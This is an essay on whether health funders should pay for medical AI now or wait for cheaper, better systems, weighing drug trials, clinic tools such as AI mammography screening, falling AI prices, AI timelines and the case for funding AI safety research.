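| Wait one year, then upgrade along the way | 1.5 | 2.5 years | 10.5 years |

This favors the safety-first side more than it may seem to. If the medical research costs $1 million a year, a funder with $2.2 million could wait a year, give $700,000 to safety research and still finish the medical project three and a half months late. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a few months matter to the patients and how much $700,000 would improve safety.

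If the funder also has to pay for trials costing $100 million, waiting a year saves less than 1% of the total bill, and patients still get the drug three and a half months later. Waiting would save much more if later AI chose better drugs, so that fewer trials failed. At the historical success rate of about 6%, researchers have to take about 17 candidates into trials for each one that succeeds, compared with ten at the 10% rate that Goldman Sachs estimated for drugs developed with AI.

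A funder can't decide when to stop waiting from cost alone, because the work will always be cheaper next year. In the example, a funder who waited five years would pay for about two months of research, and one who waited ten years would pay for less than two days. The commenter who defended health spending under Mowshowitz's post had this problem in mind. A funder has to decide how much an earlier cure is worth, and stop waiting when the next year's saving is no longer worth the delay.

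The example also assumes that AI speeds up the whole project. Suppose instead that half of the five years is spent growing cells and observing animals, which AI does not speed up, and the other half analysing the results. The team should then start the laboratory work immediately and leave the analysis until last. The experiments take two and a half years. By then AI is more than five times as fast, so the analysis takes about five months and the project ends after 2.9 years. Putting off the whole project for a year would delay the finish by more than nine months. So even someone who expects very fast progress in AI has good reason to begin the slow parts of medical research now. Starting with the slow parts works less well where researchers need AI to choose each experiment, as the Arc Institute does in its Alzheimer's work.

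### How fast AI itself gets cheaper

The price of AI has fallen by much more than half each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could get 75% on a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

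The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when AI has only just reached that level. It falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for something new before competitors catch up. A funder who wants an ability that AI has only just acquired could save almost 90% by waiting six months, if the initial rate held. For an ability AI has had for two years, the same wait would save a little over half.

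Other ways of measuring prices show a slower fall. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that quality-adjusted prices fall by about 70% a year, or a little over threefold. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a fall of only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and warns that the figure depends heavily on how one measures a model's abilities.

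Part of the difference is that *The Price of Intelligence* measures the price per token, while Roodman and Bye measure the cost of answering a question. Newer models may need far fewer tokens for the same job. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from a difficult mathematics test. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds.

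The 13-fold annual figure probably overstates the saving for medical work. Developers often make a cheap model by training it to imitate a larger one, and Epoch AI notes that such models do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished work, including failed attempts, checks and the person who signs off the result, to fall much more slowly. In a hospital that person is often a doctor, whose time does not get cheaper at the same rate. Another reader suspected that investors are subsidising the prices.

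Still, even in the slowest of these estimates, the price halves in about 16 months, slightly faster than in the astronomers' model, so the claim that later AI will be cheaper is very well supported. How much a health funder saves by waiting depends on how much of the bill is for AI.

With $1 million, the small foundation's eye screening can save the sight of 40 people today. If AI makes up a tenth of the cost and the rest goes on cameras, nurses and treatment, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI would let the foundation help 44 people next year. Even if AI became free, the number would still be 44. The same money could save the sight of 200 people only if AI made up at least 80% of today's cost. Better software could also help clinics do more by finding cases that doctors now miss or letting a nurse do a specialist's work. Those gains could be larger, but they come from better AI and changes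 in how clinics work rather than from the falling price.

### General models overtake medical ones

A trained model does not wear out, but customers soon replace it. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within 12 weeks and falls by 96% within a year, mostly because customers switch to newer models from other companies. But the market is growing so fast that a typical leading model still on sale after a year earns about as much as it did at the start. OpenRouter's customers are mainly software developers who can switch easily, and among people who use AI for translation, a leading model's share does not fall.

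Hospitals are probably slower than software developers to switch to a new model, because they have to check that it is safe. But they may have to switch anyway, because AI developers typically stop offering a model after 16 months. A hospital that builds a tool on one model may then have to test the tool again with the model's successor. The knowledge an AI developer carries from one model to the next stays useful for longer than the model itself. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this knowledge loses 40% to 50% of its value a year.

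Medical language models are the clearest example of medical AI being superseded. Developers usually make them by training a general language model further on medical material. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities and scored their advice against points that doctors had made about each case. GPT-5.2, a general model, scored highest at 39.2%, while the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%.

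That is a large gap, though Baichuan M3 beat some leading general models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the responses, which may have helped GPT-5.2. All these models are about a year old or more.

Small models show a similar pattern. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small general model with no extra medical training, had the highest average score. An even smaller general model beat several larger medical ones. *Medmarks* (2026), another set of medical tests, leaves out some older medical models as "severely outdated".

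Medical training still helps when the starting model is the same. It raised the scores of two small models by about 17% and 20% in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and *Medmarks* also found gains on most of its tests. But a newer general model often improves by more than that, so a medically trained model is likely to fall behind within a generation or two. The old model will then be of little further use, but researchers can use its training data to train the next general model, so the data is worth keeping.

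Specialised protein models have lasted better. They still outperform general models on some tasks, and biologists still use them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, slightly fewer than acknowledge using specialised tools such as AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 dates from 2020, when the best language models could barely hold a conversation. It has probably lasted because it learned from protein structures, which are much harder to obtain than medical text.

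### Sequence later, but collect the blood now

Biological data can also get cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen from around $100 million in 2001 to well under $1,000, halving about every 15 months. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI is falling four times faster.

With hindsight, a funder who wanted a large collection of genomes should have waited for the price of sequencing to fall. Few patients would have benefited from the first expensive genomes, because researchers need to compare many people to find the genes behind most common diseases. But if every funder had waited, the price would probably have fallen much more slowly, since companies developed better machines partly to sell them to the laboratories that were sequencing genomes. A single small funder can ignore this effect and let others pay for the early machines, but a very large one, such as a government,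 has to consider how much its own delay would slow the fall in price.

Waiting was also unusually safe in this case, because a person's inherited DNA hardly changes. A laboratory can freeze a 60-year-old's blood and sequence the DNA 20 years later at a fraction of today's price. But the proteins in blood change as a person ages or becomes ill, so if nobody takes a sample at 60, no future machine can measure what was in the blood that year.

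A funder can often pay now to collect and store samples, and pay later to analyse them. This keeps most of the saving from cheaper technology without losing the years of data collection that researchers need for diseases such as Alzheimer's. It does not work for every measurement, because living cells may not survive freezing in a useful state, and a patient who needs a result now cannot wait for later analysis.

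### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The strongest evidence that data can gain value as AI improves is the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of protein structures used to train AlphaFold2. For decades after its founding in 1971, researchers added structures they had worked out in the laboratory, often by firing X-rays at protein crystals. They did this to understand particular proteins, long before anyone could have trained a model like AlphaFold on the collection.

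If researchers had put off measuring protein structures until better AI came along, AlphaFold's developers would have had very little to train it on. The developers also needed a way to show that the model worked, which CASP provided. In this regular competition, teams predict protein shapes that other researchers have measured but not yet published. Mahajan and Trefethen write that many drug discovery programmes now use predicted protein structures, though they expect the benefits to patients to come later.

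Other biological datasets may not become as valuable as protein structures, which suited AI unusually well because thousands of laboratories had recorded the same kind of fact in a common format. Many other collections are small, full of errors or impossible to combine. Funders also cannot easily tell which data a future model will need. Mahajan and Trefethen say that the useful data far exceed what any one funder could pay to collect. As a starting guess, they favour data that are scarce, measure something directly, or follow a biological process through several steps.

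AI can also make further data less valuable. Now that AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins well, a laboratory gains less by measuring the shape of another ordinary protein. Mahajan and Trefethen accept that AI can increasingly find hidden patterns in incomplete biological data, "sometimes with astonishing efficiency". A funder who pays for ten years of routine measurements might find after three years that a model can predict the rest. The early measurements would still have been worth making, because the model learned from them.

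### Mathematics did not need new observations

Supersession is much stronger in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. After several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

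Anyone who had funded a ten-year search for the same proof in 2020 would have done better to wait. Once AI was capable enough, it could produce the proof without waiting for experiments, trials or any other new observations of the world, and the Lean community needed only a day to check it.

Suppose that Claude had instead designed a molecule that prevents Alzheimer's disease. Even if the design were perfect, there would be no equivalent of Lean to confirm it. Researchers would have to give the molecule to people and see who developed the disease. They would also have to test molecules that looked equally promising but turned out not to work. Better AI could reduce the number of failures, but it can check a biological prediction only against data that someone has collected.

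The difference between mathematics and biology is that a mathematician can often complete and check a result entirely on a computer. Biologists have not been slow to take up AI. Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. That is not far above the 17% of biology preprints that acknowledge language models.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that this difference will last, with the physical parts of scientific research probably advancing less than the digital parts by 2030. But it adds that people will then have strong incentives, and more resources, to speed up the physical work. Robots that run experiments around the clock could make some biological data much cheaper, as better sequencing machines did for genomes. A funder who expects this should be more willing to put off routine experiments, but not studies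 that follow people as they age.

### What to buy first

The table ranks kinds of medical AI spending by how quickly later technology replaces them, fastest first. The order is a judgement, and the middle rows are the least certain.

| What the money buys | How quickly later technology replaces it |
|---|---|
| Use of a particular AI model | Within months, as cheaper and better models appear |
| A language model with extra medical training | Within a generation or two of general models |
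| A specialised model of proteins or other molecules | Over several years so far, though general models are catching up |
| Routine measurements on samples that keep, such as sequencing DNA | The results last, but the same measurement soon costs much less |
| Difficult measurements, such as how tumours provoke the immune system | Slowly, unless a model learns to predict them |
| Clinics, trained staff and factories | Slowly, since better AI still needs them |
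| Samples and records from people followed for many years | Hardly at all, because nobody can go back and collect them |

A clinical trial loses much of its value if a better drug soon replaces the one it tested, but its records may help researchers choose the next drug, and the hospitals that took part can run another trial.

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's health grants pay for things in the lower half of the table, so supersession is a weak argument against them. The exceptions are the parts that pay for models, such as the AI that the Arc Institute trains on its brain organoids. Supersession is a much stronger argument against building a medical chatbot. A donor who wants to build one could give the money to safety research this year and would probably find a better chatbot on sale next year.

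The ranking shows only how long a purchase keeps its value, and a lasting purchase may have had little value to begin with. A freezer full of blood samples will not help anyone if the researchers did not record who later became ill. Software near the top of the table can still be worth buying if it helps enough patients before something better replaces it. For example, the foundation's screening software would be worth buying if it saved the sight of 40 people this year, even if it were obsolete by the next.

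## How long medical AI takes to reach patients and what it has delivered

Even if a purchase keeps its value, it doesn't help patients until it reaches them. Software that reads scans can start work within months of a hospital buying it, but a new drug usually takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy. A funder who expects advanced AI in 2032 should therefore judge a new drug programme very differently from a funder who expects it in 2050.

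### From an idea to an approved drug

Drug research usually starts with a target, most often a protein that plays a part in the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does and improve it until they have a candidate worth testing. They give the candidate to animals to find a dose that should be safe for people. Human trials then come in three phases:

- In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people take the drug, often healthy volunteers, so that researchers can check its safety and choose a dose.
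- In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works.
- In phase 3, researchers compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.

If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator for approval. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, writes that the whole process takes up to 15 years and $2.6 billion per drug. Such estimates spread the cost of failed drugs over the successful ones. At that price, the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge would pay for nine or ten new drugs.

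Most drugs that enter trials fail. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports an analysis of 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug against one disease. The analysis put the likelihood of approval for a programme entering phase 1 at 6.7%, down from 7.9% three years earlier. The table combines typical durations with a breakdown by phase from *Drug Discovery*, a guide by the consultancy Alacrita.

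| Stage | Typical length | Drugs left at the end, per 100 that enter trials | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a candidate | 3 to 5 years | – | Much faster: 9 to 18 months at one company |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 to 2 years | 100 | Little |
| Phase 1 | Several months | 47 | More drugs seem to pass, but the trials take as long |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | 13 | No clear change |
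| Phase 3 and the regulator's review | 1 to 4 years, then up to a year | 7 | No clear change |

A drug typically takes eight to ten years to get from its first human dose to approval. That is longer than the trials in the table add up to, because the company also has to plan and fund each trial and find hospitals and patients willing to take part.

Phase 2 is the hardest to pass, as Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* also notes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes rather different figures, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reproduces. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3. By these figures, phase 3 is the hardest to pass, but the overall success rate is about 6%, similar to the other source's.

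According to Alacrita, 45% of drug failures happen because the drug does not work well enough, 30% because it is unsafe and 12% because the molecule has poor properties, such as leaving the body too quickly. AI that designs better molecules should help most with the last two. A drug that does not work is often a good molecule aimed at the wrong target, so a better molecule for the same target would also fail. Norstella adds that research has moved into harder diseases and that many companies now pursue the same targets. Some programmes therefore end because a competitor is ahead, which better AI would not prevent.

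### Do AI-designed drugs pass more trials?

Few AI-designed drugs have been through trials, so any success rate for them is uncertain. The most cited figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which found that 80% to 90% of these drugs passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% passed phase 2. *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (AJMC, 2025) describes the phase 2 failure rate as about the same as for other drugs. Bilodeau warns that the early advantage may not last.

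How much the phase 1 advantage matters depends on how the extra drugs do in later trials. If 85 of every 100 drugs pass phase 1 instead of 47, and later success rates stay the same, almost 13 reach approval instead of 7. But if AI only makes molecules easier for volunteers to tolerate, and none of the extra 38 drugs works against the disease, approvals stay at 7 and companies pay for 38 more phase 2 trials. Goldman Sachs's estimate of a 10% success rate for AI-developed drugs falls between these two cases. There are too few phase 2 and phase 3 results to tell which case is closer to the truth.

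AIAIAI.FYI reports that by October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Some prominent attempts have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but Bilodeau reports that the treatment got no further than an early trial. Most drugs fail, so any new method of finding them would produce failures like this one.

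### Rentosertib: AI chose the target and designed the drug

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has the strongest claim of any drug to be a product of AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis.

Insilico first used AI to choose a target, and its software ranked TNIK, a protein that helps drive scarring, as the most promising of its kind. Researchers then worked out the shape of the part of TNIK that a drug could bind to. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how a second AI system generated molecules that would form a chemical bond with one spot on the protein and fill a deep pocket next to it. The company's paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that going from finding the target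 to choosing a drug candidate took roughly 18 months. The usual time is three to five years, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial in China, the first test in patients. Investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to take a placebo (17 people) or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day (18 people each) for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug.

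The trial mainly tested safety, but investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 ml, so an effect of this size would be valuable.

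The result is promising but weak. The two groups differ by about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from their confidence intervals puts the difference between slightly below zero and about 250 ml, so chance could explain all of it. Seven of the 18 people on the highest dose had a serious medical problem from any cause during the trial, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. These numbers are also too small to prove a difference, but liver damage was one of the most common reasons patients stopped taking the drug.

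Phase 3 began in September 2026 with plans for 320 patients, each taking the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's timetable, which shows where the time goes:

- Insilico expects to spend 26 months recruiting patients, until November 2028.
- The last patient then takes the drug or placebo for 12 months.
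- Analysing the results takes about a month, preparing the application another three, and the regulator's review six.

That puts approval in September 2030, four years after the trial began and almost 11 years after Insilico identified the target. The 18-month discovery stage saved 1.5 to 3.5 years, so the same drug might have taken 12 to 14 years without AI. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt that AI speeds up the work before human trials, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

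This timetable also partly supports the optimists. The drug needs only 12 of the 48 months to act in the last patient's body. The rest is recruitment, analysis and paperwork, which better organisation could shorten. With more hospitals and more money, Insilico could recruit patients twice as fast today, and approval would come 13 months earlier. About 50 sites are taking part, so on average each needs to recruit only one patient every four months.

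Zhavoronkov hopes that rentosertib will eventually do much more. Insilico looks for drug targets linked to ageing, and he thinks TNIK could matter in more than 60 conditions and perhaps in ageing itself. The phase 3 trial will collect data on patients' proteins to explore this. A drug that slowed ageing would greatly change estimates of how long people can wait for advanced AI. However, Zhavoronkov himself says that proving such an effect will take many more experiments, and one small trial in lung patients is almost no evidence of it.

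### Zasocitinib: a better drug for a known target

Zasocitinib is further along in development than rentosertib, but AI contributed less to it. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, in which the immune system causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda now owns it.

Takeda ran two phase 3 trials in 21 countries, with 693 and 1,108 patients. Investigators randomly assigned the patients to zasocitinib, a placebo or an older pill called apremilast. The table gives the 16-week results from Takeda's *Zasocitinib's Promising Phase 3 Psoriasis Results* (2026), with the smaller trial first.

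| | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 71.4% and 69.2% | 32.1% and 29.7% | 10.7% and 12.6% |
| Complete clearance | 33.4% and 25.2% | 2.9% and 4.3% | 0.7% and 1.1% |
| Serious medical problems, both trials | 3.0% | 1.5% | under 1% |

These are large effects in large trials, so there is little doubt that the drug works. Serious problems were more common with the drug than with apremilast or placebo, although Takeda says it saw no new safety concerns.

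A third trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. *EADV 2026* (Campbell, 2026) reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients, compared with 13.9% for deucravacitinib. The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

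Many people will call zasocitinib the first AI-designed drug if the FDA approves it, though Peter Tummino, president of research and development at Nimbus, said this was "not the term I would use" for the compound, which Nimbus identified in 2020. Biologists already knew that blocking the protein TYK2 helps with psoriasis, so AI did not choose the target. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds, mainly by simulating the physics of how each would fit the protein, and used machine learning alongside the simulations. Tummino described the same combination of methods in an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI greatly increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen.

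The comparison with deucravacitinib is probably the best evidence so far that computers can help find a better drug, because both pills act on the same target. But it cannot show how much of the difference came from machine learning rather than from simulation or the chemists' skill.

Zasocitinib also moved quickly, taking about seven years from identification of the compound to the expected decision. AI did not cause most of that speed. Doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared, while a lung patient in Insilico's trial has to take the pill for a year. Takeda could also afford large trials, because analysts think the drug might eventually earn $5 billion a year. The first widely celebrated AI drug may therefore be one that a company would have paid for without a donor's help.

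### What the best-funded company has to show

Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of the work on AlphaFold, is five years old and has perhaps the most advanced drug-design software anywhere, but it has no drug in human trials. On 17 November 2026, it announced that it had raised $5 billion. It reported good results in laboratory tests, including for cancer and immune diseases, and said it was moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

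Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease "maybe within the next decade or so". Dattani and Trefethen opened their podcast on AI and medicine with this remark. At the usual pace, a drug that Isomorphic first tests in humans in 2027 would reach patients between 2035 and 2037. So even if the company's software already worked perfectly, most of its first cures would come near the end of the decade he described or after it.

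Dattani also read out a warning from a blog post by Claus Wilke, who remembers earlier excitement about protein design. Papers gave the impression that researchers had worked out how to fit proteins together by 2003 and how to design enzymes by 2008, but people still work on both. Today's models are far better, so this history doesn't imply that Isomorphic will fail, but it is a reason to wait for results in patients before crediting the company with any.

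Other companies will report sooner, including Generate Biomedicines, which has two phase 3 trials of an asthma antibody. Each is planned for 786 people, with main results due in late 2028 or early 2029. The company says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly to its target and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. By 2030, trials of this drug and rentosertib should give a much better idea of whether AI-designed drugs are more likely to work.

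### Tools already in clinics

AI tools that help doctors with their existing work can reach hospitals far sooner than new drugs because they don't need to go through drug trials. Regulators check some of these tools, and strong evidence supports a few of them.

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, investigators assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

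Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists with AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, without it. False alarms barely rose, from 1.4% to 1.5% of women. The radiologists with AI also did 44% fewer readings, about 61,000 instead of 110,000. At 50 mammograms an hour, that saves one radiologist around six months of full-time work, although the clinic has to pay the software's licence fee.

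Finding more cancers is not always good for patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The investigators also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which are often dangerous ones that screening missed. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI and fewer readings was no worse on this measure. The trial has not shown that screening with AI reduces deaths.

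In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists who used AI also found more cancers, 6.7 per 1,000 women against 5.7 for those who did not use it. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

The MASAI trial took almost five years from the first woman's scan to the final result, even though it tested software rather than a drug. Developers will have improved the software several times since 2021. A trial this long will always provide evidence about an old version, so a hospital has to either buy that version or assume that the newest one is at least as good.

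AI can also help where there are too few doctors. Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult with OpenAI's help. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, to check a clinician's notes during each visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it finds a problem. The clinician still makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from more than 5,000 of these visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

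These are improvements in clinicians' work, and it is less clear that patients recovered better. When Penda's staff followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Most people who visit such a clinic have minor illnesses and recover regardless of the care they get, so even a useful tool's effect would be hard to detect. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result. Penda has since worked with PATH, a global health nonprofit, on a randomised trial of patient outcomes, which is a much better test.

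To get clinicians to use the tool, Penda's managers had to train them, have colleagues encourage them and track who was ignoring its red signals. The language model costs very little per visit, so much of the expense of a tool like this is probably staff time.

Young people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many never make the separate trip to an eye doctor. In a small 2024 trial called ACCESS, Wolf and colleagues gave 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either a referral or an immediate AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those given a referral. The result is encouraging for a small foundation considering paying for eye screening, though the trial measured whether patients completed examinations, not whether this saved their sight.

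Other results are disappointing. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. These people often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but testing the models without human users would not have revealed the problem.

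AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI did cause it, a hospital that relies on such a tool has to keep paying for it or retrain its staff.

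The benefits of AI in clinics are therefore real but modest, and they vary a lot between tools.

### When advanced AI might arrive

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked an outside panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is close to what people in this debate mean by advanced AI. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

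People at AI laboratories expect very capable systems much sooner. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These forecasts are for different milestones, so they conflict less than they seem to. An AI could make one great discovery, or do AI research well, years before it could outperform nearly all lawyers, managers and doctors. The earlier milestones may matter more for medicine, because an AI that does excellent biology would be useful even if it did other jobs poorly.

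Laboratory staff see unreleased models and know what their companies plan, but many chose to work there because they already believed advanced AI was near. The outside panel has less reason to exaggerate, but it answered before the mathematical results of late 2026, and a similar panel might well give earlier dates now. A funder has good reason to take both 2032 and 2050 seriously.

### How many years does an early start gain?

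The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a drug would prevent 50,000 deaths a year. If researchers start work in 2027, the drug reaches patients in 2037, a little faster than Insilico's timetable for rentosertib. If nobody starts, advanced AI will eventually design an equally good drug, which will take five years to get through trials and into use.

If advanced AI comes in 2032, its drug also arrives in 2037, so starting in 2027 gains nothing. If advanced AI comes in 2040, its drug arrives in 2045, so starting in 2027 gives patients the drug eight years sooner and saves 400,000 lives. The table also includes the panel's two median dates and a case in which advanced AI comes early but trials remain slow.

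| Advanced AI arrives | Years its drug then needs | Its drug reaches patients | Years gained by starting in 2027 | Lives saved by starting in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 5 | 2037 | 0 | 0 |
| 2032 | 8 | 2040 | 3 | 150,000 |
| 2040 | 5 | 2045 | 8 | 400,000 |
| 2047 | 5 | 2052 | 15 | 750,000 |
| 2050 | 5 | 2055 | 18 | 900,000 |

A funder who is unsure when advanced AI will arrive should weigh each possible date by its probability, not just use the most likely one. Suppose there is a 75% chance that it comes in 2032 and a 25% chance that it comes in 2040. If starting work on a drug early saves no additional lives with a 2032 arrival and 400,000 with a 2040 arrival, the expected gain is 100,000 lives. In either case, the money spent might have paid for safety research instead.

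The first row of the table also understates the benefit of starting early. By 2032 the early drug would be halfway through its ten years of development. If advanced AI can develop a new drug and get it to patients in five years, it can probably speed up the rest of the early drug's development too. If the second half also went twice as fast, it would take two and a half years. Patients would get the drug in mid-2034, and the early start would save 125,000 lives. Researchers who upgrade their tools during development gain time in the same way.

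Other corrections make an early start look worse. The example assumes that the drug works, but only about 6.7% of drugs that enter trials are approved, and a project that has not yet found its molecule has worse odds. At 6.7%, the expected benefit falls from 400,000 lives to about 27,000. The later drug might fail too, but advanced AI could try many alternatives quickly.

A catastrophe would also wipe out most of the gain. If advanced AI arrived in 2040 and killed everyone, the early drug would have prevented 150,000 deaths since 2037, but the people it saved would have lived at most three years longer. The table therefore gives someone who puts safety first little reason to change their mind, especially if they expect advanced AI in the early 2030s.

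The safety-first argument was that medical AI funded today would not reach patients until after dangerous AI exists. For new drugs, this is true if advanced AI arrives by the mid-2030s, but false if the outside panel's median forecasts are roughly correct. For tools used in clinics, it is false on almost any forecast. If hospitals start using a mammography tool in 2028 and something better replaces it in 2032, women will have had four years of better screening, with perhaps 1.4 more cancers found for every 1,000 women screened. How many lives that would save is unknown, because the MASAI trial did not measure deaths.

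## Whether safety research also gains from waiting

If later AI makes medical research cheaper, it should make safety research cheaper too, because researchers in both fields read papers, write code and plan experiments, and AI is getting better at all of these. Safety researchers have an extra reason to wait, because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet, while Alzheimer's researchers already have patients to study. Anyone who advises a health funder to wait for better AI therefore has to explain why a safety funder should not wait as well.

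### Safety progress in phases

Bostrom argues for doing much of the safety research late. His formula for the best launch time, which gave waits as short as eight months, assumes that research cuts the risk by the same percentage every year. Later in the paper he drops that assumption because he expects the speed of progress to depend on what researchers have available to study.

| Phase | Length | Safety progress | Reason |
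|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Until someone can build advanced AI | Moderate | Researchers have only weaker systems and theories to work with |
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very fast | They can study the real system |
| 2b | About a year | Fast | The easiest problems are gone, but the system itself helps with the rest |
| 2c | Several years | Moderate | Fewer solvable problems remain |
| 2d | Indefinite | Very slow | Only fundamental research is left |

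Bostrom calls the burst of safety progress at the start of phase 2 a "safety windfall". Researchers can probe the system under controlled conditions and raise its abilities slowly to see where it fails. A month of research then reduces the risk more than a month of research earlier or later would. This is the main reason he advises building advanced AI quickly and pausing late.

Bostrom is discussing when to launch AI, but a donor might conclude from this that most of a safety budget should wait for phase 2. Waiting would work only if phase 2 lasted long enough to spend the money. If the fastest progress lasts only weeks or months, a team that starts hiring when the system is finished will miss most of it.

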